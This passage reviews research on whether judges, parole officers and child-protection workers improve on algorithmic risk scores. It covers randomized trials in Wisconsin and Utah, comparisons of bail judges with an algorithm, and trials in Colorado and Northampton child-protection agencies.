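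Other evidence fits the idea that judges worry about blame. Virginia introduced a separate risk score for sex offenders to allow longer sentences for those at high risk. Sentences for sex offenders then fell overall, and Stevenson and Doleac suggest that a low score gave judges political cover for leniency. In *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High*, Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2024) found that judges facing reelection became much more likely, just before the vote, to follow recommendations to detain high-risk defendants.

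An earlier draft by Albright also reports that the recommendations widened the gap in how often Black and white defendants with identical scores received lenient bail, because some judges followed the recommendations more than others. This can happen even if each judge treats both groups alike. If judges who see mostly white defendants follow the recommendations and judges who see mostly Black defendants do not, white defendants get most of the benefit. The 2025 version focuses on the overall effect of recommendations and leaves this result out of its main text, so the result deserves less weight than the rest.

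### Agreement and deference in two trials

Agreement rates can overstate how much a risk score influences judges. In a randomized trial of 1,891 cases in Wisconsin, chance decided whether the judge saw the Public Safety Assessment (PSA). Decisions matched the PSA's recommendation in 75.5 percent of cases when the judge saw it and 69.9 percent when the judge did not, so seeing it increased agreement by only 5.6 percentage points.

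Imai and colleagues ran a similar trial in four Utah counties and analyzed 9,855 cases. The judges made first bail decisions from files, without a hearing. They saw the charges, a paragraph or two from the arresting officer, the results of any criminal history search they chose to make and, for a random group of defendants, the PSA. Because they heard nothing from the defendant or the lawyers, the PSA may have had more influence than it would in a courtroom.

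Judges in Utah were much harsher than the PSA recommended. The Utah percentages below are calculated from the counts and shares that Imai and colleagues report. "Release" means release without cash bail.

| | Judge did not see the PSA | Judge saw the PSA |
|---|---|---|
| Wisconsin: decision matched the recommendation | 69.9% | 75.5% |
| Utah: decision matched the recommendation | 42.3% | 48.3% |
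| Utah: release when the PSA recommended it | 20% | 28% |
| Utah: release when the PSA did not recommend it | 15% | 16% |

The PSA raised judges' agreement with its recommendations by about 6 points in both Wisconsin and Utah. Agreement in the right-hand column is much higher for the Wisconsin judge because that judge already agreed with the recommendations more often, not because the judge deferred to the PSA more. The 6 points are a net change, since some decisions may have moved away from the recommendation.

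The Utah judges responded mainly to recommendations for release. When the PSA recommended release, their release rate rose by 8 percentage points, a relative increase of about 40 percent, but they still set cash bail for most of these people. Seeing the PSA made almost no difference when it did not recommend release.

### Whether the decisions improved

In Wisconsin, seeing the PSA did not make the judge better at setting cash bail for people who would otherwise have got into trouble while sparing those who would not. Following the PSA automatically would have produced worse results than the judge's own decisions on some outcomes. The researchers also tested a large language model in the judge's place, and it did worse too.

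Imai and colleagues' conclusion about Utah depends on how bad one considers cash bail compared with a new arrest. In their raw figures, judges released about 24 percent of all defendants without cash bail when they had the PSA and 18 percent when they didn't. Within two years, 17.1 percent of defendants were arrested again with the PSA and 16.3 percent without it, a difference small enough to be chance.

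Taken at face value, these figures mean that the PSA spared about six people cash bail for each additional person arrested. Whether that is acceptable depends on how much weight someone gives to the harm of unnecessary bail compared with preventing crime. If the difference in arrests is due to chance, the PSA reduced the use of bail without increasing crime.

In their full analysis, Imai and colleagues adjust for the details of each case and try many values for these harms. When they treat cash bail as more harmful, decisions made with the PSA are better than those made without it under a wider range of assumptions. They also add a penalty for "regret", which counts against a judge who sets bail for someone who would have stayed out of trouble without it. A small penalty generally strengthens the case for the PSA, but larger ones add less, because the calculation also penalizes releasing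 people whom bail would have kept out of trouble.

### Could the studies be missing a benefit?

A more sophisticated algorithm would not have changed Virginia's results much, though defenders of risk assessment could blame them on a weak tool. The state's score had an AUC of only 0.58, close to guessing. Stevenson and Doleac built an algorithm from 1,000 decision trees, gave it more information, including race, and reached only 0.59. They suggest that people convicted of similar low-level offenses are hard to tell apart, so a tool might help more where defendants differ more widely.

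The Wisconsin trial involved only one judge, and another judge might have ignored the PSA or followed it blindly. This objection is weaker for the Virginia and Kentucky studies, which covered courts across each state.

The trials may also miss changes that come with experience. *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making over Repeated Algorithm Exposure* (Wang and Baiocchi, 2026) reviewed 274 trials of algorithmic assistance and found that only 51 dealt with how people's behavior changes as they keep using a tool. In Wisconsin and Utah, the same judges saw the PSA for some defendants and not for others. If the scores taught them something about risk that they also applied to cases without scores, the comparison would understate the benefit. Green and Chen's online participants learned this way. An earlier analysis of the Wisconsin trial found no sign that one case affected the next,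 but the test may have been too weak to detect such an effect.

Wang and Baiocchi propose assigning the tool to judges instead of to cases. Some judges would always have it, some never would, and others would start or stop using it at different times. Such a trial could separate a judge's first reaction from the effects of long use and show whether judges get worse at deciding alone after they lose the tool.

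Judges may not rely more on risk scores as they gain experience with them. Virginia's judges seemed to use the scores less over time, and Kentucky's judges gradually returned to money bail. A short trial could therefore overstate a score's lasting effect as easily as understate it.

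## Whether overriding the score improves decisions

A judge who overrides a risk assessment may have information that the tool doesn't use, such as that the defendant threatened a witness. She may have a goal besides reducing risk, such as keeping a parent at home with young children. Or she may be wrong about the risk. Court records don't distinguish between these cases, because they show only that the decision differed from the recommendation.

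Outcomes can help distinguish these explanations for overrides if the comparison holds the number of people released constant. Suppose a judge releases 80 of 100 defendants, and 12 of the 80 miss court or are arrested again. If only 10 of the 80 defendants with the lowest scores would have done so, her overrides made her decisions less accurate. If 14 would have, she knew something useful. A judge who agrees with the tool's ranking but wants to release fewer people would do exactly as well as the tool at her own release rate. Goals like keeping families together are harder to detect, because a judge who knowingly releases some riskier parents gets the same results in this comparison as one who predicts badly.

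### Bail judges compared with their algorithm

*Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) made this comparison for 62 bail judges in a large mid-Atlantic city, using 37,855 cases from 2016 to 2020. The city's tool scored defendants' risk of a new arrest from 1 to 6 and recommended detaining those who scored 6, about 16 percent of the total. Judges overrode 12 percent of release recommendations and 54 percent of detention recommendations.

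Like Kleinberg and colleagues in New York, the researchers dealt with the selective labels problem by using the roughly random assignment of cases to judges. Among defendants with scores below a given cutoff, some judges release most and others release nearly all. The researchers plotted each judge's release rate for this group against the misconduct rate, meaning the share of released defendants who missed court or were arrested again. They drew a line through the points and extended it to a release rate of 100 percent. The value at that point estimates the misconduct rate if everyone below the cutoff had been released, as the tool would have advised. By repeating this for many cutoffs, they could compare each judge with the tool at the judge's own release rate.

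An estimated 90 percent of the judges did worse than the tool, and the other 10 percent did better. On average, the judges' discretion raised the misconduct rate by 2.4 percentage points, or about 15 percent. An estimated 69 percent of judges did worse than they would have by releasing the same number of people at random.

The comparison with random choice is the shakiest of these results. The margin of error on the 69 percent is wide enough that the true share could be below half. The result also depends on an estimate that 14.7 percent of all defendants would have committed misconduct if judges had released everyone. Judges released 83 percent of defendants, and 15.9 percent of those people committed misconduct. If both figures are right, only about 9 percent of the jailed defendants would have committed misconduct if released, so judges were jailing people who were safer on average than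 those they released. If the 14.7 percent were really 16.7 percent, which is within the margin of error, the figure for jailed defendants would be about 20 percent, and judges would have been jailing riskier people than they released.

The finding that most judges did worse than the tool is better supported. In a version of the analysis that relies less on extrapolation, at least 87 percent of judges still did worse. Judges who did badly in the first half of their cases also tended to do badly in the second half, so the differences between judges were not just luck.

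### What the better judges noticed

To see what set the better judges apart, Angelova and colleagues labeled judges "low-skill" if they were at least 90 percent likely to do worse than the tool, and "high-skill" otherwise. This definition of "high-skill" is generous, since it would include a judge with an 80 percent chance of doing worse than the tool. As a group, though, the high-skill judges' decisions led to a misconduct rate 1.5 percentage points below the tool's.

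High-skill and low-skill judges overrode the tool about equally often and gave nearly the same weight to the facts it already counted, such as prior arrests. They differed in how they used the other information in the file. Low-skill judges were tougher than high-skill judges on people with no phone number or an out-of-state address, although neither fact predicted misconduct well. They were more lenient toward people with an aggravating factor in their report, such as a threat to a victim or witness, even though these factors did predict misconduct.

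Low-skill judges were also 9.9 percentage points more likely than high-skill judges to set money bail for people with the same score. High-skill judges more often ordered supervision or drug and alcohol conditions. In a survey of 28 of the judges, the high-skill group put more weight on mental health, drug use and ability to pay, while the low-skill group put more weight on race. The survey is small, but its results are consistent with the judges' decisions in court.

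Low-skill judges also overreacted to bad news. Their release rate for unrelated defendants fell by 5.6 percentage points over the four shifts after they handled the case of a defendant arrested for a serious violent crime while on pretrial release. High-skill judges' release rate barely changed. Among all judges, the drop was 10 points for non-white defendants and less than one point for white defendants. Misconduct among the people released hardly changed, so the extra detentions don't seem to have targeted the riskiest people.

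Experience, political party and a law degree made no clear difference to whether a judge was in the high-skill group, but former police officers were about 25 percentage points less likely to be in it. Judges who predicted better than the tool were also more likely to have a smaller racial gap than the tool in release rates among defendants with the same potential for misconduct.

Public pressure does not seem to make low-skill judges noticeably more accurate. The judges in *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High* became more cautious before an election and followed more of the algorithm's advice to detain, but misconduct rates changed little. Their decisions returned to normal soon after the vote.

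### Whether the judges had other goals

The law in this city lets bail judges consider a fact only if it bears on the risk of missed court or a new arrest, so they were not supposed to act on reasons other than risk, as Virginia's judges did when they were lenient with young defendants. The study also compares each judge with the tool at the same release rate, so judges who release more people because they value liberty don't look worse for it.

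The results were similar when Angelova and colleagues counted only missed court dates, only new arrests or only violent arrests, so they don't seem to depend on whether judges cared more about violence than about missed court dates. When the researchers weighted each kind of misconduct by its estimated cost to society, 91 percent of judges did worse than the tool.

They also repeated the comparison within groups defined by race, age, education and seriousness of the charge. A judge who favored young defendants might look inaccurate overall, but she should still be able to pick out the safest young people. In every group, at least 74 percent of judges did worse than the tool.

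These tests could miss a goal that judges pursue in all the groups, such as sparing parents from detention. But the law does not allow bail judges to pursue that goal, so those overrides would still be mistakes under the law.

Money bail is a more serious complication because the study counts people as detained if they could not pay. If a judge sets bail at $5,000, whether the defendant is detained depends partly on how much money they have. Some of what looks like bad prediction may therefore come from the use of bail. Low-skill judges did particularly badly in the cases where they set it.

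### Child-protection workers and faulty scores

A technical fault in Allegheny County let De-Arteaga and colleagues test whether hotline workers would follow a wrong score. After the county introduced its tool in 2016, some database queries wrongly returned zeros, so workers sometimes saw a score that was too high or too low. The researchers recalculated the scores and found that workers were less likely to follow the tool when the displayed score was wrong, even when they needed a supervisor's approval to depart from it.

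Most of the errors were small, and workers may not have noticed them. They had heard the call and could look up the family's records, so any decision that relied partly on those sources would have tended to track the correct score. Relying on those sources protects families from a faulty tool even if workers don't notice its errors. But the study compares workers' decisions with the recalculated score, not with what later happened to the children, so it doesn't show whether the overrides kept children safer.

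Workers may also have reduced racial bias by overriding the Allegheny tool. According to *Algorithmic Harms in Child Welfare* (2023), Cheng and colleagues found that the tool's decisions alone would have been more racially biased than the decisions workers made with it. But the county never let the tool decide alone, and this comparison doesn't show whether workers were fairer with the tool than they had been before it.

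The evidence on whether the tool affects racial gaps is mixed. De-Arteaga and colleagues found that introducing it did not significantly change them. Rittenhouse, Putnam-Hornstein and Vaithianathan (2026), in *Algorithms, Humans, and Racial Disparities in Child Protection Systems*, found that the gaps narrowed, though two of these three researchers helped develop the tool.

### Two trials in child protection

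*Better Together?* (Grimon and Mills, 2025) provides the best evidence that people can improve on a score. It reports a randomized trial covering 4,681 children in a Colorado county, where teams of about five social workers met each weekday morning to decide which reports of abuse or neglect to investigate. For 17 months, chance determined whether a team could see a score from 1 to 20 for the children in each family. The score predicted the risk of foster care within two years, mostly from the family's past contact with child protection. It did not include a recommendation or factor in the new allegation.

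Children whose teams had access to the score later had 21 percent fewer hospital admissions for injuries, or about 0.13 per child instead of 0.17. That result alone could be due to chance (p = 0.068), but all six hospital measures in the researchers' index of harm moved in the same direction, and the index as a whole improved. Children whose teams tried to look up the score while it was temporarily unavailable did no better than children whose teams were not meant to see it.

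The teams achieved this by investigating more of the children who later turned out to be at risk of harm and fewer of those who stayed healthier. They did not investigate more families overall, or more families with high scores. Grimon and Mills suggest that with the score, teams did not have to search through old records and could focus more on the new allegation and on changes in the family.

Their examples show why the teams could not always follow the score. A child with no history of contact would get a low score, but state law requires an investigation if the caller clearly alleges sexual abuse. Another child might score high because of a long history, even though the new report describes nothing that counts as abuse or neglect.

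Grimon and Mills estimate that the teams with the score did better than the algorithm would have done alone, and that forcing them to investigate every high-scoring child would not have helped. These estimates come from simulations, because the law did not allow a trial in which the algorithm decided. They are still evidence against rules like Allegheny County's, which makes it harder to decide not to investigate a family with a high score.

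The tool may also have reduced unnecessary investigations of Black families. Without it, teams investigated low-scoring Black children at a rate 60 percentage points higher than the rate for other low-scoring children, but the rates were similar when teams had the tool. The trial included only about 170 Black children, so the size of this change is very uncertain.

A second trial found benefits when officials acted more directly on high scores. *Predictive Risk Scores in the Public Sector* (Baron, Ghosh and Lombardo, 2026) studied 4,752 referrals in Northampton County, where supervisors decided which cases needed closer scrutiny. Showing supervisors the score led to more foster-care placements and services for the children at highest predicted risk, with little change for the others. Later reports of maltreatment fell, and the researchers found no evidence that racial gaps widened. Part of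 the fall in reports could be automatic, since a child in foster care no longer lives with the reported family.

The Colorado teams probably had more to add to their tool's score than the bail judges did. The judges usually decided from a written report, without speaking to the defendant, before a hearing that lasted less than five minutes. The Colorado social workers had a detailed allegation that the tool did not use, and they discussed it until they all agreed.

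### Parole officers and judges who follow advice

Georgia's parole officers can also override a tool that recommends one of three levels of supervision. Assamidanov and Powell (*Striking a Balance*, 2023) studied 8,352 people with scores near the boundaries between levels. Officers chose stricter supervision than the tool recommended for 1,254 of them and lighter supervision for 941. Stricter overrides were associated with a three-year rearrest rate 5.2 to 8.0 percentage points lower, depending on what the researchers controlled for. Lighter overrides made no clear difference.

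Assamidanov and Powell argue that the benefit of stricter supervision may be larger than they estimate, because officers chose it for people who seemed more dangerous. Their data make this doubtful. The people who got stricter supervision had more violent convictions, but they were older and had fewer past arrests for felonies, drugs and property crimes, so they may have been less likely to be arrested again whatever the officer did.

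Even if stricter supervision prevented arrests, that would not show that the officers were good at choosing who needed it, because it might have worked equally well on people picked at random. A fair test would compare the officers' choices with the tool's while keeping the total amount of supervision the same, as Angelova and colleagues did with release rates.

Following recommendations to release defendants may be safer than many judges think. In *What Happens When Judges Follow the Recommendations of Pretrial Detention Risk Assessment*, a 2024 report for the research organization RAND, Anwar, Engberg and colleagues compared judges by how often they followed such recommendations. About 15 percent of judges followed them less than 40 percent of the time, and 22 percent followed them more than 70 percent of the time. Judges who often followed them released more than three times as many defendants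 as judges who rarely did, yet the recidivism rate was no different. Racial gaps in detention were also smaller among judges who followed the recommendations more often.

Judges who departed from the advice often did so because they gave more weight than the tool did to criminal history and the seriousness of the charge. This resembles the double counting in Green and Chen's online experiments. However, judges who follow the advice may differ from the rest in other ways, so a reluctant judge who started following it might not get the same results.

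### Rules that rely on people to catch errors

Many policies let agencies use a risk tool if a person can overrule it. In a 2021 article, Ben Green reviewed 41 policies on human oversight and concluded that people cannot reliably do the job the policies give them, and that the promise of oversight makes it easier for agencies to adopt faulty tools. He would require an agency to show, before it adopts a tool, that the tool is appropriate and that evidence supports the planned form of oversight. The public would then be able to review the agency's justification.

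The bail study supports Green's first point, as do the online experiments in which people could not tell how accurate a score was. The child-protection studies suggest that the point is too broad, since some officials do resist bad scores or add useful information. But his second point holds even for capable officials. Allegheny County's workers may have limited the damage from a faulty tool, but their ability to do so would be a poor reason to adopt one.

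The opposite approach is to limit overrides. Angelova and colleagues estimate that letting the tool decide, at the judges' existing release rates, would prevent about 300 cases of misconduct a year in the city they studied. It would also stop the best judges from improving on the tool's decisions.

Limits on overrides can also be easy to evade. Riley (2024), in *Overriding (In)justice*, interviewed 74 people who work in the pretrial system, most of them in Virginia. Pretrial officers there calculate the score before the judge sees it, and must give a written reason if they formally override the recommendation. Some said they changed the result informally through the facts they entered. For example, the tool asks whether the defendant works at least 20 hours a week, and one officer said he did not care whether the job was on the books. Such choices may be reasonable, but they leave no record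 of an override. If agencies restrict formal overrides, officers who disagree with the tool could make more of these adjustments.

Angelova and colleagues also propose regularly telling judges which released defendants committed misconduct, so that judges learn which facts matter. But feedback made Green and Chen's participants less accurate, and hearing only about failures among released people could make judges harsher. Feedback would be more balanced if it compared a judge's record with the tool's at the same release rate.

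A court could also let only judges with a proven record depart from the tool. This would keep the useful overrides and block most of the harmful ones, but the court would need to know who the good judges are. Angelova and colleagues had an average of about 600 cases per judge, and their estimates were still generally too imprecise to identify individual judges reliably. Another option they suggest is to give the tool the facts that skilled judges use, so that every judge would benefit from them.
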